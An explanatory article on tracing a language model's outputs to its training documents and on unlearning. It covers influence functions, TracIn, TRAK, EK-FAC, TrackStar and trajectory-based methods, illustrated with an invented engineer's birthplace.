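# Tracing what a language model learned to its training documents, and undoing it

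## What does it mean to reverse what a model learned from its training documents?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until its predictions fit a very large collection of documents, most of them from the web. The model learns facts and sometimes memorizes whole passages. A person may later want it to stop repeating their private details, and a publisher may want it to stop reproducing a book. Two fields of research are relevant to such requests. Training data attribution estimates which training examples are responsible for a given output. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned the chosen data or knowledge.

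### How one document changes a model

Oda Brekkhus is an invented person, a marine engineer from Bergen, Norway. Three pages in a model's training data contain evidence of her birthplace. A biography and a news story about a prize she won both state it. The third, a newsletter from Haukeland hospital, lists her among the babies delivered there in 1968 but never mentions the city. A reader can infer Bergen from the newsletter only by knowing where the hospital is, which many other pages report.

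Training text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. In an example from *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a model trained on fairy tales and given "once upon a" will probably rank "time" highest. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The model turns input into probabilities using numbers called parameters, or weights.

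During training, the loss measures how badly the predictions fit a real document. For each token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "Bergen" a probability of 2% after "Oda Brekkhus was born in", the loss on that token is about 3.9; at 50% it would be 0.7. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. A training step moves the parameters a little way against it:

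new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

A training step on the biography makes "Bergen" more likely after Oda's name. It also shifts predictions about other engineers, about other Norwegians and in other sentences of the same form, because those predictions depend on the same parameters. The next step uses different documents and changes those parameters again. By the end of training, each parameter is the sum of a huge number of small adjustments, and the size of each adjustment depended on the earlier ones.

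A model also has far too little room to store each training document separately. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that a model can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a published model they mention, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, would have room for roughly one bit per 500 tokens. This is an extrapolation, since the largest models in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, but a moderate error would not change the conclusion. On ordinary text, the models memorised individual samples until their capacity was full, then relied more on general patterns.

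What a model retains from a document also depends on the training that follows. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained matched models, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text with extra passages inserted, including made-up biographies. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorisation of them. A model trained on them only in the last quarter retained more than one trained on them throughout. The tests give a lower bound on memorisation, so they may have missed some of what remained, but continued ordinary training had clearly removed much of what the model learned from the early passages.

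For these reasons, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) warns against picturing a model as a database. Nobody can find the biography in the model's weights and delete it the way they would delete a row from a table.

### Remembering a text and knowing a fact

Verbatim memorisation concerns the wording of training documents. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct, from the model, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) showed in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that this memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt.

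A model has factual knowledge of Oda's birthplace if it can answer a question about it whose wording appears in none of the three pages. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning, scores verbatim memory and factual knowledge separately, and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes both tests. The verbatim test gives the model the start of a training passage and measures how closely its continuation overlaps with the real one. The knowledge test asks questions about the passage and compares the model's answers with the correct ones. GPT-4 writes these questions and is instructed to avoid any that could be answered from common knowledge.

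The difference matters because a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Wei and colleagues trained some models on exact copies of biographies and others on paraphrases. At high levels of repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying a personal detail from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. It seems to have learned the facts more firmly from varied wording than it would have from repetition of one text. They also found that the models retained some kinds of detail, such as occupations and email addresses, differently from others, so a model may retain one fact from a biography but not another.

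Whether a model seems to know a fact depends on the prompt. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, one of the larger models almost always recovered a missing detail if the prompt supplied most of the others, but it did much worse when given only the name. A model can therefore pass an unlearning test that uses only one form of question while still retaining the fact.

### Supporting and influential documents

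A supporting document states or entails the fact in question. Oda's biography and the news story plainly qualify, while the hospital newsletter does so only in combination with other pages. An influential document is one whose removal or addition would change the model's output, whether or not it states the fact. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, describe the usual way to make this precise, which compares two models. Let *f* be the output of interest, say the probability of "Bergen". Let θ be the parameters after training on everything, and θ₋z the parameters after training on everything except document z. The effect of removing z is then

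*f*(θ₋z) − *f*(θ)

Influence functions estimate this difference from gradients, without the second training run.

Many documents that influence a model's factual answer don't support that answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched for the training passages that most influenced the factual answers of an 8-billion-parameter model. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have been guessing the city from the name. They also trained the model for one extra step on one document at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Sentences known to contain the fact raised it by 0.52% on average, while the sentences their gradient method ranked highest raised it by 0.90%. Pages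 about other people called Brekkhus could likewise affect the answer about Oda without supporting it.

A supporting document can also have almost no influence when measured alone. If the developers leave out only the biography, the model may still learn the birthplace from the news story, and vice versa. Removing either one changes little, though removing both might change a great deal. Rankings based on single removals can therefore miss the pages that state the fact.

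### The two tasks, and the retrained model as the standard

Tracing starts from an output and looks for the training documents that led to it. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced the name "fact tracing" for tracing factual statements. The main obstacle was that nobody knew which documents had taught a real model a given fact, so the study added invented facts to the training data. Because the researchers had written these examples themselves, they knew which ones taught each fact.

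Undoing starts from documents and ends with a changed model. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, set out the standard formulation. It divides the training data into a forget set F, whose effect should go, and a retain set R, whose effect should stay. If A is the training procedure, A(F ∪ R) is the original model and A(R) is the retrained model. An unlearning algorithm U has to get from the original to something as close as possible to the retrained model, at much lower cost:

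U(A(F ∪ R), F, R) ≈ A(R)

Few people who want something removed can supply F. Tan and Gong point out that regulators, business customers and end users have no access to the training data and would find it easier to name a piece of knowledge. Oda, for example, can name her birthplace but can't list the pages that taught it to the model. A request like hers doesn't specify which pages to leave out, so it doesn't define a retrained model to aim for. Tracing is one way to find those pages, but any page it misses stays in the retain set.

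The retrained model is used as a standard because documents that were absent from training cannot have affected its weights. Comparing against it also protects against misleading scores. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) observes that MUSE does not measure fluency. A method that destroys the model's ability to write gets a perfect zero on both memorisation tests, just as a method that removed only the target would. A retrained model still writes normally, and it may score above zero because some text is predictable even to a model that was not trained on it.

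The standard has practical weaknesses. Retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive, which is why people want unlearning algorithms. Training also involves chance. Bogen and colleagues note that two models trained on the same data can produce significantly different outputs, so a single retrained model is only one sample of the possible outcomes.

### What a retrained model could still guess

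For Oda's birthplace, the answer depends on which pages are in the forget set.

| Pages left out of training | Route to the birthplace that remains | What a retrained model might do |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | The news story states it | Give the birthplace correctly |
| Biography and news story | The newsletter names the hospital, and other pages place it in Bergen | Deduce the birthplace, if it connects the two |
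| All three | Her name suggests Norway | Guess a large Norwegian city, sometimes Bergen |

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran the retraining experiment on passages of text in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models from scratch and collected the 50-token passages that each model could complete word for word from the first half. Then they deleted those passages from the training data and trained again. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. A much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a passage, reduced this to about 1%.

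The passages survived mostly for ordinary reasons. The data still contained near-duplicates of every surviving passage that the team looked up, and the passages that got past the strict filter tended to be simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A birthplace is probably harder to filter out than a passage, since it takes only a few words and can appear in many different sentences.

The facts a model retains can also imply one it has unlearned. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model no longer gives the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but still gives the facts that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial if the remaining facts still imply the target, and deep if they do not. By its standard, the best methods achieve deep unlearning while losing as few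 other facts as possible. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, also unlearn selected supporting knowledge, and report substantially deeper forgetting with the model's general usefulness preserved. In Oda's case, it would make sense to remove the link between her and the hospital, so that the model could still place the hospital in Bergen.

Deep unlearning requires more than the retraining standard, and the two can conflict. Suppose the forget set contains the biography and the news story but not the newsletter. A retrained model may then properly deduce from the retain set that Oda was born in Bergen, and an unlearned model that cannot do so has lost something it learned from that set. But if Oda asked that nobody be able to get her birthplace out of the model, the retrained model does not meet her request. No technical measure can settle this, because the disagreement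 is over what she asked for.

Once all three pages are gone, a few correct guesses don't mean the reversal failed. A model that has seen many Norwegian names in training, but never Oda's, should still answer "Bergen" some of the time. If it gave that answer for other Norwegians but never for her, it would be showing signs of having been edited.

### Who wants this, and what they need

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims that people often conflate as unlearning: removal, which takes away the effect of chosen training data on the weights, and suppression, which keeps chosen content out of the outputs. Neither guarantees the other. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own photographs of the character. A filter that blocks Oda's birthplace leaves it in the weights,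 and the filter may need its own record of the birthplace to recognise it.

Privacy law gave the field much of its early motivation. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers often take this to cover models trained on the data, though that reading is still disputed. If Oda objects that she never consented to the use of her data, removal resolves her complaint, even if the model can still infer things about her from data that others agreed to share. If she fears exposure, she needs suppression as well. The GDPR also gives people a right to have false data corrected, which for a model means replacing the false information with the correct information.

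Copyright disputes concern the wording of training documents. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. In late 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, and an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. American courts have not yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. Under that test, a developer who reliably prevented extraction might have a defence even if traces of the work remained in the weights.

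Hazardous knowledge is the hardest case to express as a list of documents to forget. Governments and developers want models that cannot help anyone make a chemical weapon. But as Bogen and colleagues observe, a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and a forget set that prevented the derivation would also remove the model's knowledge of basic chemistry.

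## How can gradients show which documents shaped an answer?

Measuring each document's effect directly would take one extra training run per document. Influence functions replace those runs with a calculation on the finished model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that most affected a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning, and many gradient methods for language models approximate or modify their formula.

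### From a removed document to a formula

Write L(z, θ) for the loss on training example z when the parameters are θ. Training on n examples tries to minimise the average loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) · [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

The loss R has its minimum at the parameters θ̂. The gradient there is zero, written ∇R(θ̂) = 0, because otherwise a small step would lower the loss further.

Koh and Liang give example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves by some amount Δ, and the gradient of the new objective must be zero at the new minimum. For a small move, that gradient is roughly its value at θ̂ plus the curvature times Δ:

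0 ≈ ∇R(θ̂) + ε∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)] Δ

H is the Hessian of R, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, and ∇²L(z, θ̂) is the Hessian of the loss on z alone. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero. Koh and Liang also drop ε∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ, which multiplies two small quantities. Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n:

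θ̂₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Some unlearning methods apply this shift to the weights. Tracing needs one more step, from the parameters to an answer. Let the query q be the prompt "Oda Brekkhus was born in" followed by "Bergen". The dot product of the parameter shift with the gradient of the query's loss gives

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.

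With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on "Bergen", making that answer less likely, so z helped to produce it. Other conventions are common. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect on the loss of adding weight to z, so helpful documents score negative. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, also add weight but measure the answer's log-probability, so helpful documents score positive.

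Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as accounting for the resistance of the other training examples. If a change in the parameters would raise the loss on many other examples, the curvature in that direction is high and H⁻¹ shrinks the predicted effect. Part of the gradient from Oda's biography concerns how sentences about birthplaces are worded, and a great many other pages constrain that wording. Another part concerns the link between her name and Bergen, which hardly any other page affects. The inverse Hessian gives this second part more weight. When Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian in a test on handwritten digits, every training image with the same label as the query looked helpful, although many were harmful.

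### A worked example with four numbers

A simple example is a model with one parameter θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimizing half the squared error, ½(x − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient for a number x is θ − x, and the second derivative is 1 for every number, so H = 1.

For the number 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing it shifts the estimate by

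(1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

That moves the estimate from 4 to 2.5. Refitting to 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

The gap comes entirely from the term that Koh and Liang dropped. The formula uses the curvature of the full objective, which is 1, but removing one of the four examples reduces the curvature to 0.75. Dividing −1.5 by 0.75 gives the exact shift, −2. In this model the formula always predicts (n − 1)/n of the true shift, so with a million examples the error would be negligible. A neural network adds a further error because its curvature changes as the parameters move.

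Suppose the query is the number 9, whose gradient at θ = 4 is −5. The predicted change in its loss is (−5) × (−1.5) = 7.5, so the 10 was helping the model fit the 9. For a query of 1, the gradient is 3 and the predicted change is −4.5, so the 10 was making the fit worse. Refitting without the 10 actually changes the two losses by 12 and −4. The formula gets the signs right but not the sizes, which matters less for ranking documents than for predicting what their removal would do.

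### What the full calculation would cost

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, which is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid building it. They first approximate H⁻¹∇L(q, θ̂) for the query, then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. The approximation improves in steps, and each step needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues note that a good approximation often takes thousands of steps, which must be repeated for every new query.

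Computing a training gradient for every sequence in the pretraining data is a separate expense. It costs as much as pretraining itself, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars for 2023 models, and a simple implementation would repeat the computation for each query.

### Adding up training steps: TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, need no Hessian, because their method, TracIn, measures something else. It leaves the training data as it was and follows the query's loss through the run. A training step on z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), so the query's loss falls by about

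η · ∇L(q)ᵀ∇L(z)

In the example with four numbers, a step on the 10 with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ from 4 to 4.6. The formula predicts that the loss on 9 falls by 0.1 × (−5) × (−6) = 3, and it actually falls by 2.82. TracIn adds up these reductions over the steps that used z.

Developers do not keep a copy of a large model after every training step, so in practice TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, point out that this version assumes the model trains on every example once between checkpoints. Even the ideal version, which uses every step, requires training on one example per step without momentum, the carry-over from earlier gradients (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*). Training a large model that way would be far too slow. TracIn also credits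 each step with its immediate effect, even if later training reverses it.

The variant that needs the least compute takes gradients only at the final checkpoint. It is the influence function with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix, which treats every direction as having the same curvature. Documents with unusually large gradients can dominate the ranking regardless of the query. On a model with 810 million parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that the top sequences from plain gradient products had no noticeable relationship to the query, while those from the curvature-corrected method they used clearly shared words with it.

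Gradients from the final model can also miss what it learned early. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's score is p − 1. The gradient's size is 0.98 at a probability of 2% and 0.01 at 99%. By the end of training, a page that taught the model a fact may have almost no gradient left for that fact. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason their method found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts than for moderately common ones.

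### Shrinking the gradients: TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) shortens each gradient with a random projection, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix of random numbers. This turns a list of millions or billions of entries into a much shorter list of length k. Each new entry is a randomly weighted sum of the old ones, and dot products between the short lists approximate those between the long ones.

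Write φ(z) for the shortened gradient of z, and Φ for the table that stacks the shortened gradients of all training examples. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) writes out the scores, which for one training example come to

score(z, q) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) · Q(z)

ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian and has only k × k entries, so it is easy to invert. In a language model, Q(z) is one minus the average probability the model gives to the tokens of z, so examples the model already predicts well count for less. The short gradients do not depend on the query, so a developer can compute them once, store them and reuse them for every later query.

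Park and colleagues found that accuracy rises with k at first and then falls. They suspect that a smaller projection also suppresses noise. They average the scores of several trained models, and the best k grows with the number of models, but training several copies of a large language model is usually too expensive. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses what happens when k is too small. If d is the number of parameters, projection can shrink the score between related examples to about k/d of its original size, while the bound on scores between unrelated examples shrinks only to the square root of k/d of its original size. Keeping one dimension in 10,000 could therefore weaken the signal 10,000-fold and the noise only 100-fold. Under the paper's assumptions, a reliable ranking needs k to be much larger than d divided by the squared size of the true coefficients.

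### Approximating the curvature layer by layer: EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues keep the full gradients and simplify the Hessian. They use EK-FAC, an approximation that George and colleagues introduced in 2018 and that nobody had applied to influence functions before. A neural network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian alone would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC relies on the fact that, for a single token, the gradient of each weight is one of the layer's inputs multiplied by the gradient at one of its outputs.

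EK-FAC starts from the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation to the Hessian whose curvature is never negative, and treats the layers as independent. For each layer, it estimates two small matrices, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the output gradients do. Combining them approximates the layer's full curvature, assuming the inputs and output gradients are independent. The combination can be inverted by inverting the two matrices separately, and in the example each has a million entries.

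EK-FAC corrects some of the error this introduces. It takes the main directions of the two matrices, combines them into a million directions for the whole layer, and remeasures the curvature along each one from sampled gradients. It adds a small constant, called damping, to each measurement, then divides the query's gradient along each direction by the result. The dot product of this rescaled gradient with a training gradient gives the influence score.

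Fitting the curvature takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once per model. Each query then needs only matrix multiplications, whereas the older solver has to start again every time. When Grosse and colleagues computed influence for several queries, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than the older solver and about as accurate. They applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters, though only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights.

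Grosse and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the work of computing training gradients. The first was to filter the data with a version of BM25, a search method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and compute gradients only for the top 10,000 sequences. For a question about Oda, this filter would probably keep the pages that name her and discard pages about other Norwegians, even if those affect the answer. The second was to process many queries together, so that each training gradient is computed only once and compared with hundreds of compressed query gradients. This removes the bias towards shared words, but they could still search only a fraction of the pretraining data. They scanned at least 10 million sequences for most of their analyses.

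A score of 1 means that one extra copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight queries whose score distributions Grosse and colleagues plotted, no sequence exceeded 1 and scores above 0.1 were rare. These answers seem to have depended on many sequences, each with a small effect. A score can also be split into contributions from layers and tokens, which can help find the relevant sentence in a long page, but this is only a guide because the gradient at one token depends on the text around it. Training sequences had significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A page that reads "Bergen is the birthplace of Oda Brekkhus" could therefore score close to zero for a query that ends in "Bergen", even though it states the fact.

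Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *dattri-LLM*, which can save memory by storing a layer's inputs and output gradients without multiplying them out. For a 512-token sequence and a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this means storing about 4 million numbers instead of 17 million. The saving disappears for long sequences, so the software estimates which form is more efficient for each operation. They ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. But each timed run scored only 512 training sequences, so searching such a model's entire training data remains a much larger job.

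### TrackStar's five steps

Chang and colleagues wanted to search everything that an 8-billion-parameter model had read, without filtering. Their method, TrackStar, turns each training passage and each query into a short list of numbers that it can compare quickly:

1. **Optimiser correction.** It divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size, which the training algorithm has already recorded. Otherwise a few parameters with very large gradients would dominate.
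2. **Projection.** It shortens the gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, as TRAK does. Correcting individual parameters has to come first, because projection mixes them together.
3. **Mixed Hessian.** It corrects for curvature with a matrix R, which blends statistics from the training passages with statistics from the queries.
4. **Unit normalisation.** It rescales every list to length 1, so that a passage cannot rank highly just because its gradient is large.
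5. **Dot product.** It multiplies the query's list with each passage's list and ranks the passages by the result.

In symbols, the list for an example z before normalisation is

G(z) = R^(−½) · P · [∇L(z) / √V]

Here V holds the recorded average squares of the gradient entries and P is the random projection. The power of −½ applies half of the curvature correction to the passage and half to the query, so the dot product includes the full correction.

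The mixed Hessian corrects for what the gradients of questions with a fixed form have in common. The gradient for "Oda Brekkhus was born in" is much like the gradient for the same sentence about anyone else, so earlier methods tended to retrieve passages that merely resembled the sentence. Because these shared components are large in the query statistics, R reduces their weight. When searching the full training data, Chang and colleagues gave the query statistics 99% of the weight in the blend, which reduced the influence of roughly the 1,000 components most typical of the task.

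In tests of TrackStar, normalisation improved the results most. Without it, long irrelevant passages often ranked highest. But normalisation also makes the score favour passages with a large effect on the query relative to their effect on the model overall, so the score no longer estimates how much the query's loss would change if a passage were absent.

The index for 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes, or about a quarter of a megabyte per passage. The text itself probably fits into less than one terabyte. Longer lists of numbers helped little with smaller models, but results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at 65,536 numbers, the most that fit in memory. Building the index requires computing a gradient for every passage, and the search compares each query with all of them, so the computation for both steps grows in proportion to the amount of training data.

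### Following the training path

Except for TracIn, these methods look only at the finished model or at a few finished copies. Another family works through the training run. It estimates what would have happened if one step had left out z and everything else had continued in the same order. Leaving z out shifts the parameters slightly, and every later step then changes that shift. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the standard approximation. If the model used z at step s, then

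change in L(q) ≈ ηₛ · ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ · [∏ (I − ηₜHₜ)] · ∇L(z, θₛ)

The product ∏ runs over all later steps t, each with its own learning rate ηₜ and Hessian Hₜ, and I is the identity matrix. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 1, each later step multiplies the shift by 0.9, so about 12% of it remains after 20 steps. In a direction with no curvature, the shift would stay the same.

This also gives another way to derive the inverse Hessian. If z comes up at every step, its latest appearance contributes 0.1 times the gradient to the final parameters, the one before it 0.09 times, the one before that 0.081 times, and so on. Over a long run these factors add up to 1, the inverse of the curvature. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, given long enough training, influence functions approximate the calculation along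 the path, even if the loss has many minima. The proof still needs assumptions about how training behaves, but weaker ones than the original derivation.

The full calculation requires curvature information from every training step. SOURCE, a 2024 method, reduces the computation by dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025, differentiates through the actual training run instead of approximating it in segments. This gives a more accurate derivative but requires working back through the run for each query.

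Deng and colleagues examined where these methods go wrong by comparing scores from an efficient version of the formula above with the effect of retraining without an example. The largest avoidable error came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing methods assumed simple gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which uses running averages of past gradients and their squares to set the size of each step. Leaving out one example therefore alters later steps through those averages as well as through the parameters.

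Accounting for the AdamW optimizer raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2, a small language model, at the highest learning rate tested. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

Most of the remaining error came from treating each step as linear, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of steps that followed. In small image classifiers, the corrected method ranked examples almost perfectly if they were used shortly before the end of training, but less well if they were used earlier. This is discouraging for tracing facts, since a model may have been trained on the relevant page hundreds of thousands of steps before training ended. However, Deng and colleagues found a way to estimate each example's error from the original run, without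 retraining. In the same classifiers, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89.

### Unlearning the answer instead

The influence formula gives the same result if the query and the training example swap places, because the Hessian is symmetric. To first order, training on the biography has the same effect on the model's answer as training on the answer has on the model's predictions for the biography. A method can therefore change the model once, using the query, and look for the training documents whose loss changes most. This requires only each document's loss, which takes less compute than its gradient.

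Isonuma and Titov's method, UnTrac, has two versions. The direct version unlearns a training dataset by gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on that dataset, and measures how the model's predictions on test data change. The inverse version unlearns the test data and measures how the loss on each training dataset changes, so it needs only one round of unlearning however many datasets are compared. Both versions score whole datasets rather than single documents.

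*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) extended the inverse approach to individual passages and to full sentences written by a model. Its method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model, then takes ten gradient steps on each, making the generated sentence less likely in one copy and more likely in the other. A rough curvature correction keeps the steps away from parameters that matter for the rest of the training data. DABGO then computes the loss of every training passage under both copies and ranks the passages by the absolute difference between the two losses. Using both copies worked better than unlearning alone.

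Berdoz and colleagues also removed the top-ranked passages and retrained the model, which few studies have the compute to do. This raised the loss on the generated sentences more than removing passages chosen by BM25, by TrackStar without its query-specific Hessian, or by a text-embedding search. The test covered only four sentences and a model trained on 2 million tokens of literature. The method would be hard to use on a large model because each new query requires two passes over all the training data, while TrackStar can reuse its index. Because the method takes the absolute difference, a page that made "Bergen" less likely could also rank as high as one that made it more likely.

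### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation at the start of this section requires that the loss has only one minimum, that training reached it, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Large neural networks meet none of these conditions. Developers stop training before the loss stops falling, and the loss has almost no curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. Where the curvature is 0.001, the inverse Hessian multiplies the gradient in that direction by 1,000. Where it is negative, the predicted shift has the wrong sign. The Gauss–Newton Hessian removes negative curvature, and damping limits the multiplication. For example, a damping constant of 0.1 reduces the factor of 1,000 to about 10. However, both fixes also change what the formula estimates.

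Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between influence functions and actual retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters and may reach a different minimum, while the formula describes a small change to the existing model.
- Damping penalises movement away from the current parameters.
- If training stopped early, further training without z also improves the fit to everything else, and that has nothing to do with z.
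- The formula approximates a curved response with a straight line.
- The solver only approximates the inverse Hessian.

The first three parts caused most of the mismatch in every type of network they tested. In a small language model, the largest was the effect of stopping early. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions fairly accurately answer a different question, which they called the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the result of choosing new parameters θ to minimise

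(change in predictions on the training data) − ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ̂‖²

Here θ̂ is the model's final parameters, whether or not training reached a minimum, and λ is the damping constant. The PBRF raises the loss on z while keeping the model's other predictions and its parameters close to their current values. Bae and colleagues removed random images from a training set of handwritten digits and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three alternatives. The table gives the correlations.

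| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training without the image | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The PBRF is now the usual justification for applying influence functions to neural networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a formulation that avoids the unrealistic assumptions. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF rather than against retraining, and they caution that it probably misses large reorganisations inside a model during training. For Oda's biography, the PBRF describes a finished model that gets worse at predicting the biography while its predictions on the news story stay nearly the same, which is closer to mild unlearning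 than to a model that was never trained on the page.

Randomness in the starting parameters and the order of the training examples also makes a document's effect hard to measure. Suppose one run gives "Bergen" a probability of 60% and another gives it 35%. If removing the biography lowers the probability by two points on average, comparing one model trained with it and one trained without it reveals almost nothing about its effect. The scores vary too. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK selected inconsistent sets of influential examples when only the order of the training data changed.

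Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose treating training as a draw from a range of possible models and asking how removing a document would change that range. In a small regression problem, removing one data point barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run, so a ranking based on averages would have missed that point's influence. Estimating the whole range takes many training runs, which is feasible for the small networks in their experiments but not for a large language model. Methods that follow the training path avoid this problem by holding the run's random choices fixed. These methods estimate a document's effect on the particular model someone is using, which is often what a person complaining about an output wants to know, but they don't predict what a new training run would produce.

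Finally, scores for single documents can mislead about the effect of a group. Under the straight-line approximation, the predicted effect of removing several documents is the sum of their separate effects. Oda's biography and the news story may each score near zero because the other remains, so their sum is also near zero, even if removing both would eliminate the answer. Bae and colleagues found that the approximation's error rose sharply as they removed more of the training data.

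## How often do attribution methods find the documents that state a fact?

Researchers score attribution methods in several ways, and a method can do well on one score and badly on another. Some scores count how often supporting documents appear near the top of the method's ranking, and others measure whether the top-ranked documents affect the model.

### How researchers score a ranking

Suppose a method ranks every training page by its influence on the answer "Bergen", and Oda's biography comes third and the news story fortieth. Recall at k is the share of supporting documents that appear in the top k, so recall at 10 is one half if these two pages are the only supporting documents. Chang and colleagues use a more lenient version, which counts a fact as found if any supporting passage reaches the top ten. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all the facts in a test, of one divided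 by the rank of the highest-placed supporting document. The fact about Oda contributes 1/3 to this average because the biography ranks third.

Chang and colleagues' tail-patch test measures how much the answer's probability rises after one extra training step on a retrieved document, averaged over the top ten documents for each fact. But adding a document is different from removing it, and the model has already trained on these documents. The test also favours gradient methods, because they rank documents by a version of the dot product that approximates the effect of such a step.

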